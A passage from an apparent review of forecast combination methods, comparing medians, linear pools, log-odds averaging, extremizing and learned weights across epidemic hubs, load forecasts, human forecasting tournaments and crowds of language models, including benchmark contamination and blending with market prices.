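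Scores are available for short-term forecasts, and they suggest that hub combinations are too narrow. FluSight's 95% intervals contained between 81% and 92% of outcomes in the six sets of forecasts in the table. Ray and colleagues found that combined forecasts of COVID-19 deaths also tended to be too narrow, while those of cases tended to be too low. The extra width of a linear pool should help when combinations are too narrow. However, it would not correct case forecasts that are too low, and it would let a single extreme submission stretch the forecast. The hubs chose medians because they are much less sensitive to such submissions, and switching to a linear pool would lose some of that protection.

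### Whether the conditions held

| Forecasts | Condition for a gain | Did it hold? | Did the gain follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal temperature, DEMETER | Overconfident models | Yes | Yes, but recalibrating one model could do about as well |
| Weather up to 15 days ahead | Weaker models add information to the best | For the best four, not for all nine | Only with the best four |
| Cyclone tracks, 2020 | The best model depends on the weather | Yes, most clearly up to 60 hours | Yes, 7% to 10% over the simple average |
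| Load, provisional figures | Past errors show which correction to trust | Yes | Large in three zones, small or negligible in four |
| Load, provisional figures for learning and settled ones for scoring | Both sets of figures agree | Only in Hungary, closely | Clear in Hungary and Germany, reversed in Italy |
| COVID-19 deaths | Stable differences between teams | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 cases | Stable differences between teams | No | No, trained weights did worse |
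| Influenza admissions | Stable differences between teams | Only in part | Different methods won each season |

Gains appeared mostly where the condition held. Germany was an exception. Its load figures had the second-largest revision, but the combination still improved on the published forecast by 25%.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in some rows the explanation came after the result. Weigel and his coauthors derived the condition about overconfidence from artificial forecasts and then checked it on real ones. Kim and colleagues identified their conditions from failed experiments, and Ray and colleagues explained the difference between cases and deaths after seeing it. These two later explanations are plausible but have yet to be tested on new data.

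Some conditions are also more useful than others for choosing a method. A weather centre can measure overconfidence by comparing the spread of its past ensemble forecasts with their errors, and overconfidence usually changes slowly unless the centre changes its model. A hub can measure how stable its teams have been, but the team that led the case forecasts in July 2021 had the worst score a few weeks later. The stability condition therefore explains why trained weights failed in that wave, but it would have given little warning.

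### Live operation and backtests

This section covers three kinds of study. Seasonal hindcasts apply today's models to past years. The tests on load, influenza and the nine weather centres use forecasts that organisations actually issued, but researchers combined them afterwards. The COVID-19 comparison from May 2021 used real forecasts and methods that Ray and colleagues had fixed in advance, and the hub has a record of the weighted median forecasts submitted each week.

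Only the live comparison shows how a method copes with unplanned events, such as a leading team leaving, a health department adding a backlog of deaths to a single day, or a new variant making last month's best team the worst. A backtest can include such events only if the archive preserves them and the researcher doesn't remove them. Kim and colleagues excluded the Netherlands from their main results because its published forecast exceeded 500 gigawatts for 96 hours, when the actual load was about 13.5 gigawatts. They reported the Dutch results separately, and the combination improved on the published forecast there by 15%. But the faulty episode fell in the training period, so the test doesn't show what the combination would do if such a fault occurred in live use. Even their provisional load figures may include corrections made after the first release, because the archive keeps only the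 values that were current when it was compiled.

Causes are hard to separate in live forecasting. The teams, the variants and the vaccination rate all changed between the hub's development period and its live test. The case forecasts could have switched from gain to loss because the methods were tuned too closely to the first period, because one strong team left, or because two sudden waves were harder to predict. Ray and colleagues ran trained and equal weights side by side on the same submissions, which separates the effect of the weights from changes in the teams but can't show what would have happened if that team had stayed. Teams can also see one another's published forecasts and may adjust their own, and a forecast that leads people to take precautions can change the outcome it predicted.

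Real-time forecast records also grow slowly. The COVID-19 comparison covers 46 weekly forecast dates in more than 50 states and territories, but the Delta and Omicron waves reached most of these places at similar times. The conclusion about trained weights for case forecasts therefore depends heavily on those two waves.

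## Evidence from people and language models forecasting events

Forecast hubs predict numbers such as weekly deaths, while forecasting tournaments and prediction platforms mostly ask yes-or-no questions about single events, such as whether a government will fall by a certain date. Many people each give a probability, and the organisers score the forecasts once the answer is known, usually with the Brier score or the logarithmic score. The logarithmic scores below have their sign reversed, so lower is better for both. Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% both have a Brier score close to 1, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9.

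These datasets contain far more forecasts than outcomes. *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2017) shows the record for one question, whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade any of eight large French banks in the second half of 2012. The question drew 1,669 forecasts from 522 people but produced only one outcome, which was no downgrade. A question about Italian banks in the same months would hardly have provided an independent second outcome.

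Rules for combining probabilities often give results only a few percentage points apart, which makes the rules hard to rank. Suppose the right probability is 75% on every question, and one rule gives 75% while another gives 70%. The expected difference in Brier score is 0.0025, and detecting it with 80% power takes about 2,350 independent questions. If the second rule gives 65%, about 590 questions are enough.

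### The Good Judgment Project

The best-known data on human forecasters come from the Good Judgment Project, which in 2011 entered a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. It recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast international political events and let them update their forecasts at any time.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues argued in 2014 that a crowd's combined forecasts should be extremized, meaning moved closer to 0% or 100%, for two reasons. First, people hold different pieces of evidence, as in the theory of information overlap. Second, probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone who should say 97% can err upwards by at most 3 points but downwards by much more, so errors in confident forecasts tend to pull the average towards the middle.

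In the same year, Satopää, Baron and colleagues compared several rules on 69 of the project's questions, with about 1,300 forecasters. Averaging the log-odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, gave a better Brier score than the simple average or the median. Extremizing the result improved the score further, and this version ranked first.

With only 69 questions, the data left a wide range of plausible extremizing factors. If a crowd had said 80% on all 69 and 55 of the events had happened, it would look perfectly calibrated, but the true frequency could still be anywhere from about 70% to 89%. The right factor to multiply the log-odds by could then be as low as 0.6, which moves forecasts towards 50%, or as high as 1.5.

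Satopää, Jensen and colleagues used a method that needs no past outcomes. From the forecasts alone, they estimated how much each person knew and how much each pair's information overlapped. For 522 forecasters, this meant estimating 136,503 quantities. Standard optimisation methods can handle only about 45 forecasters, so they developed their own procedure. The resulting combinations beat averages and medians both on the project's questions and on guesses by 416 students about the weights of 20 people in photographs. Satopää and colleagues conclude that forecasts differ more because people have different information than because of random error. That may well be true of volunteers who each read different news, but it is less likely to be true of forecasters who all work from the same few sources.

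### Tests on Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a public forecasting website. Unlike in many tournaments, people can see the crowd's current forecast before giving their own. In 2021, analysts applied various combination rules to 899 of its resolved yes-or-no questions. The table shows versions of these rules that give recent forecasts more weight.

| Combination | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
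|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Log-odds averaging | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Simple average, extremized by 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Log-odds averaging, extremized by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Log-odds averaging, theory-based factor, base rate 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Log-odds averaging, theory-based factor, base rate 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Always forecasting 36% | 0.230 | 0.652 |

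Log-odds averaging beat the median and the simple average, as it had in the Good Judgment data. But it also tends to give more extreme forecasts than the simple average, so it could win in an underconfident crowd for that reason alone. The fourth and fifth rows allow a rough check. When each rule is extremized by its own best factor, the gap in logarithmic score between log-odds averaging and the simple average falls from 0.022 to 0.005. Most of the advantage seems to come from the more extreme forecasts, and only a little from how log-odds averaging treats disagreement. A 1978 experiment by David Seaver, in which 11 groups of four people answered 100 general-knowledge questions, also found little difference between the two rules. However, none of the individual probabilities was below 5% or above 95%, where the two rules differ most.

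The weights mattered more than the combination rule. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the Brier score of log-odds averaging from 0.130 to 0.116, a gain more than twice the gap between log-odds averaging and the simple average.

The size of the extremizing factor also mattered. An earlier trial on about 850 questions used a factor of 2.5, which improved the Brier score by only 0.001 and worsened the logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.386. A factor of 2.5 turns a forecast of 10% into 0.4%, and if the event happens, the logarithmic score is 5.5 instead of 2.3. A factor of 1.5 did better than leaving the forecasts unchanged.

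The analysts chose the factors of 1.55 and 1.60 in the table after seeing how these questions turned out, which gives those factors an unfair advantage. The factor from Neyman and Roughgarden's theorem depends only on the number of forecasters, and is 1.72 for 78 people, the typical number on these questions. Applied to log-odds, where the theorem's guarantee does not hold, it performed as well as the best factor chosen with hindsight. This is the most persuasive result among the extremized rows because nobody fitted anything to the data.

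The last improvement came from replacing the assumed base rate of 50% with 36%, the share of these questions that had resolved as yes. With a factor of 1.72, a crowd forecast of 40% moves up to 43% instead of down to 33%. The analysts took the 36% from the questions they were scoring, so the improvement from 0.111 to 0.106 is partly due to hindsight. But the share of yes answers had been fairly steady over time, which suggests that someone forecasting in real time would have kept much of the gain. On a new platform, or after a change in the kind of questions, forecasters would have no such record.

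### Rankings that changed on later questions

Some of these rankings did not last. In the first trial, the best simple rule was the geometric mean of the probabilities, without adjusting the chances of yes and no to add up to 100%. This rule pulls every forecast downwards, which helped because Metaculus users had overestimated how often events would happen. Rewording every question so that yes became no would have put the rule at a disadvantage. In a later re-run, the rule no longer beat log-odds averaging. Metaculus's algorithm, which had scored best in the first trial, also did worse on later questions.

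The gaps between the standard rules also narrowed. Over 856 questions, log-odds averaging had a Brier score of 0.116, the median 0.121 and the simple average 0.122. On the latest 330 questions, the scores were 0.090, 0.091 and 0.094 respectively.

One explanation is that the crowd became less underconfident. By Metaculus's own measure, its forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% afterwards. Extremizing, and the milder version of it built into log-odds averaging, would then have less to correct. Forecasters may have become more skilled or more numerous. Since they could see the crowd's forecast, they may also have absorbed one another's information, which would reduce the need to extremize, as the overlap theory predicts.

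The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but thin. All the scores were lower on the recent questions, so those questions were probably easier and left less room for differences between rules. A fixed extremizing factor of 1.5 still helped on the latest 330 questions. But when an analyst chose the factor from the previous 100 questions and applied it to the next ones, as a real user would have to, the result over about 200 questions was almost indistinguishable from the median or from plain log-odds averaging. Whether to extremize a crowd's forecast depends on the crowd's recent calibration, and a factor borrowed from the Good Judgment Project could easily have been too large for Metaculus after 2020.

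### Crowds of language models

Large language models can answer the same questions for a few cents each. Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) made an early claim that a crowd of these models can match a human crowd. They asked 12 models to forecast 31 yes-or-no questions from a live tournament and took the median. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 human forecasters. The events had not yet happened, so no model could have learned the answers in training. But 31 questions are very few. If the difference in Brier score between the two crowds has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, the test would reliably detect only a very large gap, of about 0.10 or more.

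Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, reached a much less favourable result with more questions and a stronger benchmark. He asked 15 models, without internet search, about 208 questions from Manifold, a prediction market where people trade with play money and the price serves as the crowd's probability. The models' simple average had a Brier score of 0.266, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, while the final market price scored 0.098.

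Final market prices reflect news that arrived long after the models' training ended, so Douven also compared each model with the market price at its training cutoff. The models' scores were still 1.6 to 2.6 times as bad as the market's, and the average of all 15 was twice as bad as the market price in August 2025, the latest cutoff.

That matching still favors the market. About three quarters of the questions had resolved by August 2025, so their last price before the cutoff is the closing price. A trader on the final day knew nearly everything about the question, while a model may have seen little or no news about it in training. The comparison is fairer for three GPT models whose training ended in September 2024, when only 27 of the 208 questions had resolved. Their Brier scores were 1.6 to 1.7 times the market's, so the gap is probably somewhat smaller than a factor of two, but still large.

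### Models that have seen the outcome

Contamination (training on text that reveals the outcome) is easy to see in Douven's data. GPT-5.2 was on the right side of 50% for 78% of the questions that resolved before its training cutoff but 51% of those that resolved later. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 70% and 44%.

Contamination can also distort comparisons between pools of models. The average of ten large commercial models had a Brier score of 0.254 on the 208 questions, and the average of five small models that run on a personal computer had 0.345, which is 36% worse. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, the scores were 0.312 and 0.340, a gap of only 9%. The ranking of individual models also changed, with Claude Opus 4.6 falling from second to ninth and the small LLaMA 3.1 8B rising from fourteenth to sixth. Estimating weights on the older questions would have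 favored models for their memory, which does not help them forecast future events.

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured leakage through search engines by saving what four search services returned for questions whose outcomes were still unknown. After 60 of the questions had settled, they reran the searches with filters meant to remove later pages. Forecasts by the model Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.224 with the saved results, but 0.137 and 0.080 with the filtered results from two of the services. The filtered results from the second service nearly stated the outcome for 92% of the questions. These false gains are many times larger than any gain researchers have found from changing the combination rule.

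### Averaging runs of one model

A model can give quite different answers to the same question, because its output is partly random and its searches can find different pages. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that runs several copies of a forecasting agent and combines their answers. They found that single runs varied so much that they had to average them to reach good accuracy.

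Suppose the right probability is 85%, but a model says 60% on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between runs. Its expected Brier score is

0.85 × 0.15 + (0.85 − 0.60)² + 0.15²/N,

where N is the number of runs. The first term is the uncertainty of the event itself, the second is the model's bias and the third is noise. One run scores 0.213 on average, ten runs score 0.192, and an unlimited number would score 0.190. A forecast of 85% would score 0.128. Ten runs remove nine tenths of the noise but leave the bias, because every run has the same training and so makes the same kind of mistake.

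Alur and colleagues think most language models have this kind of bias. In their experience, the models hedge towards 50%, probably as a side effect of training on human feedback, and may answer 60% when the right probability is 85%. The system corrects for this with Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past forecasts and outcomes and applies it to new forecasts. When the past forecasts were too cautious, Platt scaling is a form of extremizing. Moving 60% to 85% requires multiplying the log-odds by about 4.3, a far larger factor than any that suited the Metaculus crowd.

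A language model asked to read all the individual forecasts and produce a better final number did worse than the simple average because it gave too much weight to outliers. A supervising agent helped by looking for disagreements between the runs and then searching for facts to settle them. The search adds information, which no weighting of existing forecasts can do.

Averaging forecasts from different models gave only a tiny gain in ForecastGym, although it should help more than averaging repeated forecasts from one model, since different models need not make the same errors. Four models from four companies read the same search results for 144 questions and had Brier scores of 0.217, 0.218, 0.220 and 0.244 on the last forecast before each event. The mean of the four forecasts scored 0.219, which was better than the models' average score of 0.225 but no better than the best single model. By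 Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, the difference of 0.006 is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean, so the models typically differed from the mean by only about 8 percentage points.

Shared evidence explains part of this similarity. For a question about an album's first-week sales, all four search services returned projections of at most 46,000 units. The market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. No weighted average of models relying on the same outdated projections could have corrected their error. In cases where the models trailed the market badly, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models never saw as to information they misread. A language model that knew the outcomes made those judgements, so the ratio is approximate.

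### Learned weights for pools of models

Estimated weights have done better on forecasts from language models than on forecasts from professional economists. Douven trained two rules on the 160 earlier questions and tested them on the 94 later ones. A logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the forecasts and converts it to a probability, had a Brier score of 0.241. A small neural network scored 0.264 and the simple average 0.313.

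Douven attributes the gain to differences between the models' errors. The regression gave more weight to models whose errors were less correlated with the others', and its weights were hardly related to accuracy. But a forecast of 50% on all 94 questions would have scored 0.25, better than the neural network and almost as good as the regression. Much of the gain may come from removing overconfidence. One formula that Douven derived from the neural network uses the difference between two models' forecasts and can only give probabilities between 27% and 73%. It scored 0.243, about as well as the regression on all 15 models.

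The ranking of the simple rules supports the same conclusion. For the ten large models on the 94 later questions, the simple average scored 0.312, the median 0.343 and log-odds averaging 0.360, the reverse of their order on Metaculus. Log-odds averaging gives extreme forecasts more influence, which helped with an underconfident human crowd but hurt with models that were confidently wrong.

In a larger study, *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker models can together match a stronger one. They used ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects forecasts from many models on questions that have not yet resolved. They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, each with at least 1,000 forecasts in common, and compared all 1,121 pairs of weaker models with the most accurate model in their group.

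| Rule for combining the pair | Pairs that matched or beat the strongest model | Pairs that matched or beat both their members |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights on probabilities | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Learned weights on log-odds | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Simple average | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Log-odds averaging | 4.6% | 61.5% |
| Four rules from robustness theory | 3.2% to 4.3% | 53.5% to 58.7% |

The last row covers fixed rules that, like Neyman and Roughgarden's, are designed to give a good worst-case guarantee. These rules did slightly worse than the simple average, which does not contradict the theorems behind them.

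The learned weights don't have to sum to one, which probably accounts for much of their success. In one group, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, weighted 0.52, and Mistral Large, weighted 0.14. If both forecasts are 60%, the combined forecast is about 40%. The pair's Brier score was 0.148, against 0.177 for the strongest model. A rule like this mostly corrects a shared tendency to overestimate how often events happen, and a single model could benefit from the same correction. For some pairs of newer models, the weights summed to about one, which makes the rule closer to an ordinary weighted average.

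Peng and colleagues checked this by recalibrating each weaker model separately. The best recalibrated model matched or beat the strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups, and the best learned pair did so in 11. The best recalibrated model was at least as good as the best pair in only 2 groups. So combining seems to add something beyond recalibration, but the comparison favours pairs, because the researchers picked the best model and the best pair using the test scores and had more pairs to choose from. A group of 18 models has 17 weaker ones and 136 possible pairs of them, so the best pair is more likely to have scored well by luck.

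The percentages in the table avoid that problem because they include every pair. But the weights come from a random half of each group's questions rather than from the earlier ones. The two halves cover the same dates and sometimes include parts of the same compound question. Someone forecasting next month's events would have to use weights from previous months, which might not fit as well. Douven's split by date is closer to real use, though his test set is small. Adding more models hardly helped. The best pool matched or beat the strongest model in 11 groups with two members, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five.

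### Adding model forecasts to a market price

A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still improve it. Let B be a Brier score, w the weight on the models, and S the mean squared difference between the models' forecasts and the market price. The weighted version of Krogh and Vedelsby's identity gives

B(blend) = w × B(models) + (1 − w) × B(market) − w(1 − w) × S.

Giving the models a small weight therefore helps if their Brier score is worse than the market's by less than S. If the gap is larger than S, no positive weight helps. For example, if the models' score is 0.01 worse and S is 0.03, the best weight on the models is one third, and the blend's score is 0.003 better than the market's.

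Two studies got different results on this condition. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 questions from actively traded prediction markets. The system did slightly worse than the market price, but a blend of the two did better than the market price alone. Tao and colleagues found no such gain.

| Forecast in ForecastGym | Last forecast before the event | All forecast dates |
|---|---|---|
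| Best single model | 0.217 | 0.222 |
| Mean of four models | 0.219 | 0.224 |
| Median of four models | 0.215 | 0.222 |
| 50% models, 50% market | 0.189 | 0.205 |
| 20% models, 80% market | 0.179 | 0.200 |
| Market price | 0.176 | 0.199 |

The scores of the two blends imply that S was about 0.034 on the last date, while the models trailed the market by 0.043, so no positive weight on the models would have helped. Over all dates, S and the models' gap to the market are both about 0.025, so the best weight on the models is close to zero. Tao and colleagues found a similar result in simulated trading. When a model's forecast differed from the market price by more than 5 points, they placed a small bet on the model's side and sold at the next forecast date. All four models lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar because prices tended to move further from the model's forecast.

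The mean of the four models' forecasts was only about half as good as the market at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. It was as well calibrated as the market, so extremizing it would not have closed the gap.

### Why the model studies disagree

Much of the disagreement about whether models match people comes from which people they are compared with, and the choice of questions also matters. Schoenegger and colleagues used a tournament panel, mostly generalists answering at one point in time. Traders in a market choose questions they know something about and can react to news and to one another. Alur and colleagues' system matched superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments) on ForecastBench questions but trailed the market on harder ones.

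Access to news matters just as much. Douven's models had none, and every one scored worse than a constant 50% forecast. The four models in ForecastGym were newer than Douven's, but without search results they also scored worse than a constant 50%, between 0.258 and 0.300. With search results, all four scored better than a constant 50%. Switching the search service changed one model's score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 difference between the best and worst of the four models.

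Alur and colleagues found a gain from blending in 2025, and Tao and colleagues found none in late 2026. Newer models don't explain the difference, but the design of the search may. Alur and colleagues' agents decided what to look for next, while the ForecastGym models read a fixed set of results. ForecastGym also dropped questions on which the market was already below 10% or above 90%. More than half of its forecasts were about sports results, where the models were within 0.004 of the market and had little to add. The larger losses came on questions about subjects like album sales and awards.

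Leakage is another possible reason. Alur and colleagues' 1,610 questions had already resolved, so their agents had to search without seeing pages from after the forecast date. They built a procedure to detect leaks, and their system was competitive with the market on a modest number of live questions, so leaks are unlikely to explain the whole result. But a small leak could be enough to make a blend that only matches the market seem to beat it. ForecastGym avoids that risk by saving its search results in advance, but this limits it to a single batch of 144 questions collected over two weeks in September 2026.
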